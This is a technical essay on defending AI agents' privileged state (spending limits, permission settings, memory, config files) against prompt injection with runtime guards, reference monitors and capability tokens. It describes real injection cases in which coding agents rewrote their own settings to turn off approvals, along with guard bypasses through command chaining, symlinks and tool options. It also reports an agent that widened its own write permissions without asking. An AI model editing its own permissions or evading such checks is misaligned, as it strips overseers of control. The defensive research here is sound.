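# Runtime guards, capability tokens and static typing for protecting an AI agent's privileged state from untrusted input

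## Privileged state and how untrusted input reaches it

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that feeds it input and carries out the tool calls it generates. People use agents to answer email, write software and move money. An agent's privileged state is the stored data that determines what it may do: its instructions, spending limits, permission settings, list of tools, credentials and long-term memory. The agent also reads emails, web pages, files and tool results that a stranger may have written. This untrusted input can contain text that the model follows as if the user had written it, an attack called prompt injection.

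An injection that changes an agent's privileged state has a longer-lasting effect than one that makes the agent send a single bad email, because the change widens what the agent may do in every later action of the session (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). Software engineers have three established ways to protect such state: a check at each attempted write, an unforgeable token that the writer must hold, and a type system that rejects an offending program before it runs. The guarantee each method provides depends on how the write arrives.

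### The agent loop

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a model, a set of tools and a context, which is the accumulated text of the task so far. The program runs a short loop over them:

1. It builds the context from the developer's system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request.
2. It sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a tool call or a final answer.
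3. If the model returned a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the context.
4. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the model gives a final answer.

Untrusted input enters at step 3. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a security review of the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor, traces one request through this loop. The editor labels each message as system text, user text or tool output, but the server then combines the messages into a single text prompt. The labels remain in the prompt only as text, and nothing forces the model to respect them. In the review's tests, tool output could make GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 deviate from the user's request.

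Some newer models do better than those 2025 models. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections that the experimenters tried in a Slack and a banking setting. But a model that resists most injections may still follow one, and an attacker can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, which leaves an attacker to look for the remaining 1%. A developer also cannot simply have the model ignore every instruction in a tool result, because an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is a set of instructions from outside.

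### A refund agent

For example, a shop might run a Python agent that reads customers' emails and pays refunds of up to 100 dollars to people on a payee list.

```python
class Settings:
    def __init__(self):
        self.limit = 100                    # dollars per refund
        self.payees = {"ana@example.com"}   # who may receive one

settings = Settings()

def refund(payee, amount):                  # a tool the model can call
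    if payee not in settings.payees or amount > settings.limit:
        return "refused"
    return send_money(payee, amount)

def change_setting(name, value):            # another tool
    setattr(settings, name, value)
```

Ana emails about a broken order. She adds that the finance department has approved a higher limit, and that the assistant should set it to 5,000 before paying her 4,800. If the model follows these instructions, it proposes `change_setting("limit", 5000)` and then `refund("ana@example.com", 4800)`. The check inside `refund` has no bug, but it compares 4,800 with the new limit of 5,000, so `refund` makes the payment.

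Some real products give agents a tool like `change_setting`. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, studied Dispach, an agent runtime that gives every agent a configuration tool by default and saves changes without asking the user. Their work began with an incident that involved no attacker, in which a user asked for a file in a directory where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the directory to its own list of writable places and then wrote the file. In their tests without any protection, a GPT-5.6 model saved a protected value on 25 of 72 ordinary requests. The user had named the change in 17 of those requests and had only described a goal in the other 8.

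### What counts as privileged state

The refund agent has two privileged fields, but larger agents spread their privileged state over many files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) maps this state in OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. OpenClaw keeps its persona and rules in files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, its learned facts in MEMORY.md, and its added abilities in a folder of skills. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent designs, adds that OpenClaw stores API keys and access tokens as plain text in the same home directory.

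Hossain and Mahmud sort configuration fields by what they control. Capability fields determine what the agent may do, such as which tools it has. Scope fields determine where it may act and who may reach it. Gate fields control the enforcement mechanism itself, such as the list of forbidden commands. A gate field is the most valuable target for an attacker, since one write to it can disable the check on everything else. However, a capability change can also give the agent access to fields of every type. In Dispach, the agent may enable a shell and then use it to rewrite the whole configuration file.

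Tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent's memory, like its permission flags, can be dangerous if corrupted. They connected OpenClaw to live Gmail and Stripe accounts, planted false content in one session, and made a related request in a later one. One fabricated memory made unauthorised payments look like routine business. Across four models, the average rate of harmful actions rose from 24.6% with clean state to 74.4% with poisoned memory. The models accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories when they were planted. The test harness delivered its prompts over the chat channel, so these figures measure how readily the agents rewrote their own files, not how often a stranger's email would succeed.

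### How the write arrives

The weakest attacker worth worrying about is a value-level attacker, who can only corrupt a value that the agent copies from untrusted input. Suppose the shop's owner tells the refund agent to add a supplier to the payee list, using the address in the supplier's latest email. The agent makes the tool call the owner wanted, but the attacker has supplied the address in it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists attacker-supplied values for financial parameters separately from injected instructions.

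A call-level attacker can make the model propose tool calls with arguments the attacker chooses. Ana's email about the limit is an example. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, but there are other ways. Kim, Choi and Lee describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent fetches the guide from a fake repository and runs the attacker's commands. They class this as data injection because the guide need not address the model, since the user had already asked the agent to follow whatever it found. The distinction hardly matters for the safety of privileged state, because the attacker still chose a shell command.

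Call-level power also gives access to any settings or memory kept in files. A developer might delete `change_setting` from the refund agent and move the limit into `settings.json`, but leave the agent a general tool for writing files. The limit is then as exposed as before, and a changed value now survives a restart.

A code-level attacker has code running inside the same process as the privileged state. If the refund agent runs model-written Python in its own process, the line `settings.limit = 5000` raises the limit without any tool call that a guard could inspect, because Python lets any code in the process change an object's attributes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that a local agent's prompt builder, tool dispatcher, memory writer and permission gate all run with the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any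 one of them. A script that runs as a separate process cannot assign to a variable in the agent's memory, but it can overwrite any file that the user can.

Untrusted input can also change privileged state without the attacker writing to it directly. Some agents have a defence that learns security rules from harmful episodes. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* shows that a single successful injection can lead such a defence to write an over-broad rule, which then blocks legitimate work.

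### Amp and Copilot

In the summer of 2025, Johann Rehberger, who publishes security research as Embrace The Red, found flaws in two coding agents. They show how few steps it can take to get from a file edit to full control.

Amp, made by Sourcegraph, kept its settings in the user's VS Code settings file, outside the project folder. This is normally a sensible place because most agents can write only inside the project, but Amp could write outside it without asking. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* demonstrates an attack using text in a comment in a small C program, which takes effect when the developer asks Amp to explain the file. The text makes Amp add an entry to its list of MCP servers (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting outside tools, and each entry includes the command that starts the server). Amp immediately ran the command, which only opened the calculator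 in the demonstration, but a real attacker would have chosen a more harmful one. The same access let an injection edit the list of shell commands that Amp runs without approval, where a single asterisk would have allowed every command. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days, though the report does not describe the change. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend that such files be immutable to the agent and that a human approve any change.

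Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an injection that adds the line `"chat.tools.autoApprove": true` to the settings file in the project's `.vscode` folder. This switched off every confirmation, so Copilot could run shell commands and browse the web without human approval. GitHub's review confirms the attack and explains why the editor's own safeguard failed to stop it. VS Code showed each edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but only after saving the file, and it reloads settings as soon as they change. The review also describes a second attack that used the same gap to replace an MCP server's start command, which opened the calculator before there was time to click either button.

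Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025 and considered it fixed with Microsoft's August updates. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official entry for CVE-2025-53773, rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10. It lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12, but the demonstration ran in VS Code. For VS Code, GitHub's review lists a ban on edits outside the project folder, which would not have stopped this attack because the file was inside that folder. The more relevant change, a confirmation before the agent edits sensitive files, reached all users with Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released on 11 September. That version also renamed the auto-approve setting, did not carry over old values, and put a warning in front of it.

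In November, Microsoft (2025) disclosed that an attacker could bypass even the new confirmation for sensitive files through a path traversal, a flaw in which a program fails to confine a file path to its intended directory. Amazon's Kiro editor had similar problems. Rehberger first showed, in Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, that the agent could write to its own list of trusted commands. Fishbein (2026) then found, in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, that Kiro protected other file paths but not the file that lists its MCP servers. Hidden text on a web page was enough to make the agent rewrite that file, and where Kiro displayed a warning, it reloaded the file whatever the user answered. Amazon had patched this by April 2026. Locking an agent out of its own files also does not help if a second agent on the same machine can edit them, as Willison (2025) noted in *24th September 2025*.

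### The property to protect

Copilot asked for confirmation before running terminal commands, but the file editor provided a way around this check. Complete mediation requires every access to pass through the check. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the check must run each time, without relying on an earlier approval. Kiro's unprotected file clearly violates complete mediation, and so does the refund agent's limit once any file tool can reach it.

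A check also depends on its own code, the place where it looks up the rules, and the screen on which the owner approves a change. These make up the trusted base, the components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The trusted base should exclude any settings file that the agent can edit and, if the guarantee is to be more than probabilistic, the model.

The strongest guarantee one could ask for is noninterference: changing the untrusted input cannot change the protected state at all. Write *T* for the trusted inputs, which are the developer's code and the owner's commands, *U* for the untrusted ones, and *S*(*T*, *U*) for the privileged state at the end of a run. With the model's random choices held fixed, noninterference requires

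*S*(*T*, *U*) = *S*(*T*, *U*′) for every *T*, *U* and *U*′.

Noninterference requires the limit to be the same whatever Ana's email contains. The owner can still read her complaint and type in a new limit, since a typed command belongs to *T*. But noninterference rules out the supplier request, because the same command from the owner would add a different address to the payee list depending on the email. To allow the request, the system needs a deliberate, authorised step that changes the address from untrusted to trusted, such as a screen where the owner confirms the exact address. This step is called endorsement, and systems can detect where it is needed by attaching integrity labels to data, which mark whether untrusted sources influenced it.

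So the practical goal is an integrity property slightly weaker than noninterference. Untrusted input may inform the agent, but it may not set these fields without an authorised step. A chat message is a poor authorised step when strangers can write to the same agent. Dispach's configuration tool cannot distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's, so Hossain and Mahmud have the owner edit the file directly to widen the agent's scope. The property also covers only the fields it names. If Ana lies about the broken order and gets 90 dollars for it, the limit and the payee list are unchanged, but the shop has still lost the money.

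## Runtime guards that check each write

A runtime guard is trusted code that receives every attempted write or tool call while the program runs and allows or refuses it. Computer scientists call this a reference monitor, an idea that the slide deck *Science of Security Historical Perspective* traces to Anderson in 1972. A reference monitor must check every event (complete mediation), block any that would break the policy, and be impossible for the program it controls to tamper with.

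*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) adapts this to agents in three phases. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, a checker that contains no language model allows or rejects it, and a trusted adapter carries out allowed actions. If the checker is correct and every action passes through it, injected text cannot make a forbidden action run, even if it misleads the model. The model may still propose forbidden actions, and an attacker can still do harm through permitted ones.

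### A guard for the refund agent

For each attempted write, a guard goes through four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before anything changes.
2. It looks up the policy and its own current state.
3. It allows or refuses the call.
4. It updates its state, so that later decisions can depend on this one.

Suppose the shop lets the agent change a setting only if the owner has confirmed that exact change on a settings page. The model has no tool that reaches this page.

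```python
class Guard:
    def __init__(self):
        self.confirmed = None             # the change the owner has approved

    def confirm(self, name, value):       # only the owner's settings page calls this
        self.confirmed = (name, value)

    def decide(self, name, value):
        if (name, value) != self.confirmed:
            return False
        self.confirmed = None             # one confirmation, one change
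        return True

guard = Guard()

def change_setting(name, value):          # the model's tool, now guarded
    if not guard.decide(name, value):
        return "refused"
    setattr(settings, name, value)
    return "changed"
```

Ana's email arrives, and the model again proposes `change_setting("limit", 5000)`, which calls `guard.decide` before it changes the setting. The owner has confirmed nothing, so `confirmed` is `None`, the comparison fails, and the limit stays at 100. The program adds "refused" to the context. If the model then tries `refund("ana@example.com", 4800)`, the old check inside `refund` compares 4,800 with 100 and refuses that too. A more persuasive email would make no difference, because neither comparison uses the email's wording.

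The guard is less effective against a value-level attacker. If an attacker plants an address for a supplier in an email and the owner confirms it, the guard allows the write because it cannot check whose address it is. A code-level attacker can bypass the guard altogether by assigning to `guard.confirmed` from inside the process.

### What a guard can enforce

A guard bases each decision only on the events of the current run so far. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that this restricts such a monitor to enforcing safety properties. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing later in the run can repair the violation. Let *P* be the set of runs that the policy allows. *P* is a safety property if every run *σ* outside *P* has a finite prefix *τ* such that no run beginning with *τ* is in *P*.

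"The limit changes only after the owner confirms the change" is a safety property, because the first unconfirmed write permanently violates it. A requirement that the agent eventually answer every customer is not a safety property, since a customer who is still waiting could always be answered later.

Noninterference is not a safety property either, since it compares two runs. One version of the refund agent might raise the limit to 5,000 every evening because its owner programmed it to, while another does so only if someone has requested it by email. On a day when Ana emails that request, both agents read the email and then set the limit to 5,000. Only the first satisfies noninterference, but a guard receives the same sequence of events from both, so it has to allow both or refuse both.

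A guard can still achieve noninterference with a stricter rule that refuses every write to the limit after the first untrusted read. The final limit then depends only on what happened before that read, assuming the agent reads its email at fixed times so that a sender cannot choose when the writes stop. However, this rule also blocks the harmless evening change.

The guard in the code above does not quite guarantee noninterference. If the owner confirms a limit of 200 but leaves the agent to make the change, an email could cause the model to skip the call. The limit would then stay at 100, so its final value depends on the email. The owner can prevent this by having the settings page write the value directly.

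A guard must also be able to stop an event, which is not always possible. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, VS Code's undo button came too late, so the user could only observe the write.

### When to take a tool away

The rule "no writes after an untrusted read" doesn't specify exactly when refusals must start or when they may end. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) answers both questions for one class of agents with machine-checked proofs. Its framework, PlanTERS, covers agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, and a trusted interpreter runs them. The model does language work such as summarising, but an injection can make it insert its own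 tool calls between the steps.

PlanTERS describes a monitor as an initial state and two functions. The decision function takes the current state, a tool and the tool's arguments, and returns "allowed" or "denied" and a new state. The update function changes the state after other events, such as a trusted input or an untrusted read. In the refund guard, `confirmed` is the state, `decide` is the decision function, and `confirm` acts as the update function.

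A fence is a simple monitor of this kind. Its state is the set *C* of tools the agent may currently use, and it allows a call to tool *t* only if *t* is in *C*. When the agent reads untrusted content, the update function removes a fixed set *R* of tools from *C*.

Dongol judges an agent by comparing it with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it lets an attacker tell two values of the user's private data apart only when the reference agent would too. For example, if a user wants their assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who injects "send your calendar" learns nothing they couldn't have learned by requesting a meeting, so the agent passes. If the injection also extracts a password reset code, the agent fails. An agent whose monitor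 refuses everything passes trivially, so a developer has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

The fence theorem covers an agent whose fence removes every tool an injection can call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores one. Such an agent is relatively secure for every plan and every text the attacker might write. The proof compares the real agent with a reference agent step by step. Each time the model makes an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and nothing changes, so the reference agent can wait while the real agent takes that step.

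The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call. It also assumes that the model obeys injections at moments fixed in advance, so the timing cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's reply. The attacker may see the content and order of the messages they receive, but not their timing.

Three of Dongol's example agents show why the timing of the fence matters. In each, the plan itself calls a lock that disables the tool for sending messages.

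| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected message can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | read email, read secret, lock | the secret |
| Middle Fence | read email, lock, read secret | private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | lock, read email | nothing, because the monitor refuses it |

An agent that handles one request after another must eventually get its tools back. In the example Stale Loop, a trusted report at the start of each round makes the sending tool available again while the previous round's email is still in the model's context. The model then follows the instructions in the old email. Session Loop avoids this by starting a model session with an empty context before it restores the tool.

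Long-term memory can undo that remedy. In 2024 Rehberger published an attack in which a web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory. The instruction loaded in every later conversation and made ChatGPT leak the user's messages through the addresses of images it displayed. In Dongol's model of the attack, the fence treats the memory as part of the fresh session, so the image tool stays available after the instruction loads. Treating the memory as untrusted content fixes this, because loading it then closes the fence like any other untrusted read.

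These theorems concern leaks. PlanTERS does not cover hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything, for example by raising a refund limit. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, such as the refund agent, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The fence still works for the refund agent, because once `change_setting` is out of the set, the monitor refuses every call to it, whatever the model has read.

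That protection fails when an injection can write without calling a tool. In the example Poisoned Variable, the injected text is a small program that makes no calls but copies a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. If the write persists in the plan's memory, the plan's own permitted message leaks the secret, and the fence does not stop it. A sandbox that discards the injected program's writes prevents this attack. The danger is more direct for an agent with privileged state, because the injection could overwrite the spending limit itself.

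### Approving a tool or an exact call

A fence removes a tool completely, but the agent sometimes needs that tool after reading an email. The user can then approve the action, and the scope of that approval matters a great deal.

In Tool Approval, one of Dongol's examples, the monitor lets the next message through, whatever it contains, once the user has approved a reply. An injection that acts between the approval and the reply can therefore send private data. It also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the user's own reply. Under Call Approval, the monitor allows only a message with exactly the approved content, so the attacker receives only what the user approved. Call Approval still leaks a little through timing. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected call succeeds and the message goes out one step early, so an attacker with a clock can tell that the two are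 equal.

The refund guard follows the second design. If it had stored only the fact that the owner approved a change to the limit, Ana's email could have determined the new value. Accepting the same approval repeatedly would be a separate weakness, which the guard avoids by clearing `confirmed`.

A budget allows a fixed number of calls but, like approving a tool, doesn't control which calls are made. In Budget Race, the agent may send one message, and the injection uses that call before the plan can. In Budget First, the plan sends its message before the agent reads any email, so no call remains for an injection to use.

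A monitor can leak private information by refusing a call. In Permission Probe, an injected email makes the model call an internal tool that a private setting either permits or forbids. If the monitor refuses the call and the attacker learns this from an error message, the attacker knows the setting.

### Rules that a model writes

The refund guard needs only one rule, but a general assistant needs different rules for each task, and no developer can write them all in advance. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. Each rule in a Progent policy allows or forbids calls to a tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the guard blocks any call that no rule allows. For the refund agent, a policy could allow `refund` when the payee is on the list and the amount is at most 100. If the policy had no rule for `change_setting`,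 the guard would block it.

Progent has the model write the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted. But the request may not show which tools the agent needs. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, for example, the agent must read the email to find out. So after a tool call, Progent may have the model propose a new policy based on the result. Untrusted input can then influence the guard's rules, which are also privileged state.

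Progent controls this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Lowering the maximum refund from 100 to 40 passes this test. Raising it to 5,000 fails because the solver finds a call, such as a refund of 4,800, that only the new policy allows. Any such expansion requires approval, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

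In tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent reduced the share of successful injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on the second benchmark used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

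However, these results barely test monotonic confinement. To simulate a careless user, the experimenters had the system approve every expansion automatically, and the property doesn't cover approved expansions. The low rates therefore reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The first policy, without updates, already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Planting text aimed at the policy writer, such as a request to allow all tools, raised the success rate only slightly.

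In another configuration, a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and no attack succeeded. This result assumed a careful reviewer who never allowed payments to arbitrary recipients and could recognise a malicious address. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was modest.

Progent's rules also apply to one call at a time. A rule that allows refunds of up to 100 dollars would allow fifty of them in a row. To stop that, the guard would have to keep a running total in its own state.

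### Rules that match text

A guard can have the right policy and still misread the action. This happens easily when the action is a shell command and the rules match its text. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, cite a fault reported in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March 2026. When a command consisted of several parts joined by `&&`, the program compared only the first part with its list of forbidden commands. If the refund agent kept its limit in a file, a guard with this fault could let the following line through, even with a rule against `sed -i`, the command that edits a file in place:

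```sh
cd shop && sed -i 's/100/5000/' settings.json
```

Fixing the fault would not make text matching reliable. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to run Python can put the forbidden operation inside a Python string, which a matcher for shell commands does not check. An allowed command can also have unsafe options. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, describes an attack that used `git show`, a command on an agent's list of safe, read-only operations. Its `--output` option let the attacker overwrite git's configuration file, and the next routine `git diff` ran a program named in that file.

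*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) presents a guard, built and tested on Linux, that checks a structured record of each command instead of its shell text. A separate component translates the command into this record, which lists the operation, its operands and the actual files they refer to. The guard applies seven rules to the record and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". It judges each file by its actual location on disk, so a different spelling of the path does not change the decision.

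The guard was correct on all 61 cases in a fixed test set, with and without a declaration of the intended targets. But one person wrote both the rules and the cases, so the cases could miss the same problems as the rules. To look for such gaps, Jing planted 50 faults in the guard, one at a time, and reran the tests, which detected 46. One of the four undetected faults left `su`, the command for switching to another user's account, off the list of privileged tools.

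Jing also ran 65 scripts on a test machine. Without the guard, 25 of them had an effect that the policy forbids. With the guard, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can use, allowed 8 of the 25 effects when given the same policy.

The translation step is now part of the trusted base, and it had a serious bug. It turned a script with a syntax error into a record with no target, so the guard found nothing to refuse and let the script through. The translation step now reports a failure in such cases, and the guard refuses the script. Other limits come from the design. The guard checks consecutive statements separately, so if the first changes where the system looks for programs, the guard doesn't take that into account when it checks a program name in the second. Its rules also apply to files, so they don't cover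 a network request that involves none.

### Targets that change after the check

Suppose a guard lets the refund agent write to `notes.txt` but not to `settings.json`. An attacker can make `notes.txt` a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another) to `settings.json`. The guard then approves a write to `notes.txt`, but the operating system changes `settings.json`. Commey reports that six coding assistants wrote through such links to files in the user's home directory, while their approval dialogs showed only the link's name.

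It helps if the guard follows the link before deciding whether to allow the write, but another process could still replace an ordinary folder with a link between the check and the write. An agent that can run programs may be able to start such a process itself.

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), closes the gap by checking again at the moment of use. Its guard works out which file a request refers to and applies the policy to that file. It then opens the path one folder at a time and stops if it meets a link. For a read, it also compares the file's ID number on disk with the one recorded during the check. For a write, it creates a temporary file in the folder it has reached and moves it into place, which replaces a link at the destination instead of following it. Each approval covers a single use of a particular request on a particular file, so an agent cannot get approval for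 one file and then substitute another.

### Write paths that miss the guard

These precautions help only if a write reaches the guard, which can depend on how a developer installs it. Progent can run inside the agent's program or as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it misses any built-in tool that does not use MCP.

A permitted write can also take effect later, outside the guard's control. Commey describes seven escapes from agent sandboxes. In most of them, the sandbox itself stayed intact, but the agent wrote a file in the project folder that an editor or another program outside the sandbox later executed. A guard therefore needs rules for files that other programs treat as instructions, such as an editor's task list. Mac file systems usually ignore case, so on a Mac those rules must cover `.VSCODE/tasks.json` as well as `.vscode/tasks.json`.

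The guard's own records need protection too. Two of Jing's 65 test scripts attacked the log that recorded the experiment. In a run without the guard, one of them emptied the log, erasing 47 rows of results.

ZTAC tries to close every path around the guard by running the whole agent in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The agent can reach files, programs or the network only through a connection to the guard, and it cannot even read its own project folder directly. Programs that the guard starts for the agent run in a second sandbox with rules generated from the same policy.

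Commey tested a Mac version of ZTAC against 74 attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents, and assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. A list of permitted tools failed to stop 66 of the attacks. Adding the kind of command sandbox that existing products use reduced that number to 56. ZTAC failed to stop 2, both of which hid a secret in traffic to a permitted server, and it held 14 others for a person to review.

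This protection interfered with some ordinary work. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with 8 approval prompts, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. The check was fast, taking about 4 milliseconds for a request that did nothing else. While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC. In seven, the guard had checked a name that turned out to refer to something else.

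## Capability tokens as permission to write

A guard must work out what a name refers to before deciding whether to allow a write, and most of the flaws Commey found in ZTAC were mistakes at this step. A capability token combines the name and the permission in one unforgeable value, so there is no separate name to misread. Only a component that holds the token for the refund limit can change that limit.

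In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy traces the need for capability tokens to an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The FORTRAN compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

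The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and could not indicate which one applied to a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

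With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and each user supplies a token for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no token for that file and so cannot supply one. The system never needs to check who is making a request. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, by Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007), contrasts this with an access control list, which records who may use each resource. Under such a list, even a game of Solitaire runs with all its user's privileges. The list does make it easier to find out afterwards who was responsible, because every action carries a user's identity.

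### Object references

Inside a single program, an ordinary object reference can serve as the token. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on how separately written programs can cooperate without damaging each other, builds access control on this idea. The developer controls what each component can affect by choosing which references it receives. According to Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a component can obtain a capability in only three ways: by creating the object itself, by receiving a reference when the program starts, or by receiving one later from a component that already has it.

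*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close) describes a restricted version of Java that enforces this. One example is a log whose only method adds an entry. Code needs a reference to the log to affect it, and even then can only add entries, not delete them. A reviewer can confirm both restrictions by reading only the short `Log` class.

This works only if components cannot obtain references in other ways. Joe-E therefore keeps capabilities out of global variables, where any code could use them. It also blocks the language features that let code read an object's private fields, and most of Java's standard library, which lets any code write to any file the process can reach.

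The original refund agent breaks the rule about global variables, because every function in the program can use `settings`. A capability version creates the settings inside a function and gives the power to change the limit only to the page that handles the owner's login:

```python
class LimitSetter:                     # holding this object is the permission
    def __init__(self, settings):
        self._settings = settings

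    def set(self, value):
        self._settings.limit = value

def start():
    settings = Settings()              # no longer a global variable

    def refund(payee, amount):         # compares with the limit, never changes it
        if payee not in settings.payees or amount > settings.limit:
            return "refused"
        return send_money(payee, amount)

    owner_page = OwnerPage(LimitSetter(settings))
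    agent = RefundAgent(tools=[refund])
    return owner_page, agent
```

When Ana's email arrives, the model can still propose `change_setting("limit", 5000)`, but the agent has no such tool. The program chose the agent's tools before reading the email, so nothing in the email can add one.

In Python, this protects against attacks through text and tool calls, but not against an attacker who can run code in the same process, because that code can use introspection to reach the settings object from `refund`. The agent's other tools can also bypass the protection, as in the earlier case where a general file tool could overwrite a saved limit. Semgrep points out that an agent connected to several MCP servers holds the combined authority of all of them, so an injection in an email can invoke an unrelated shell tool.

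### Macaroons

Code in a memory-safe language cannot forge an object reference, because the language has no operation that turns text into one. But a message between processes is made of bytes, and the sender can write any bytes. A token sent between processes therefore needs a signature that nobody can compute without a secret key.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a capability token whose permissions its holder can reduce without contacting the service that issued it. The token relies on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Someone who has the message and the code can't work out the key.

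Suppose the refund limit is stored in a separate settings service with a secret root key *K*. When the owner logs in, the service creates a token for the settings page. It starts with an identifier and adds two restrictions, called caveats:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "setting = limit")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "value ≤ 200")

Each code becomes the key for the next. The finished token contains the identifier, the two caveats and *s*₂, but not *K*, *s*₀ or *s*₁.

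The owner may want an assistant to be able to change the limit until six in the evening. The settings page computes

*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 18:00")

and sends the assistant a token with three caveats and *s*₃. To remove the time caveat, the assistant would need *s*₂, which is the key that produced *s*₃ and which HMAC does not reveal. Changing 200 to 5,000 would require *s*₁.

When the assistant uses the token, the service starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*₃. It also checks every caveat against the request. Since all of them must hold, a new caveat can only narrow the token. Deriving a weaker token this way is called attenuation. If the assistant adds "value ≤ 9000", the older limit of 200 still applies. Attenuation restricts only the recipient of the weaker token, so the settings page, which still has *s*₂, can use its original token after six.

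A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as one that records the owner's approvals. The component adding the caveat chooses a new key and encrypts one copy for the approval service and another for the settings service. If the approval service finds that the condition is met, it uses the key to create a second macaroon as proof. The sender then ties this proof to the main token by hashing their signatures together, so that a dishonest service that receives both cannot use the proof with its own token.

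HMAC is also fast. In tests on an older server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC and 458 for an RSA signature, a common kind of public-key signature. But a service needs *K* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *K* can create one with any rights.

### Biscuit

That disadvantage becomes serious when many services need to check the same tokens. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that if every service has the root key, an attacker who breaks into any one of them can forge tokens for all the others. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs tokens with a private key, and other services check them with a public key, which cannot be used to create them.

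According to the specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, a token consists of a series of blocks:

1. The issuer writes the rights into the first block, adds a new public key, and signs both with the root private key. It puts the private key that matches the new public key into the token.
2. To restrict the token, a holder writes a new block, generates another key pair, and signs the block and the new public key with the private key from the token.
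3. The holder replaces that private key with the newly generated one and passes the token on.

A recipient cannot remove the last block, because that would require the private key that the previous holder took out of the token. A holder can also seal a token by adding a final signature with the last private key and then discarding the key, so that nobody can add another block.

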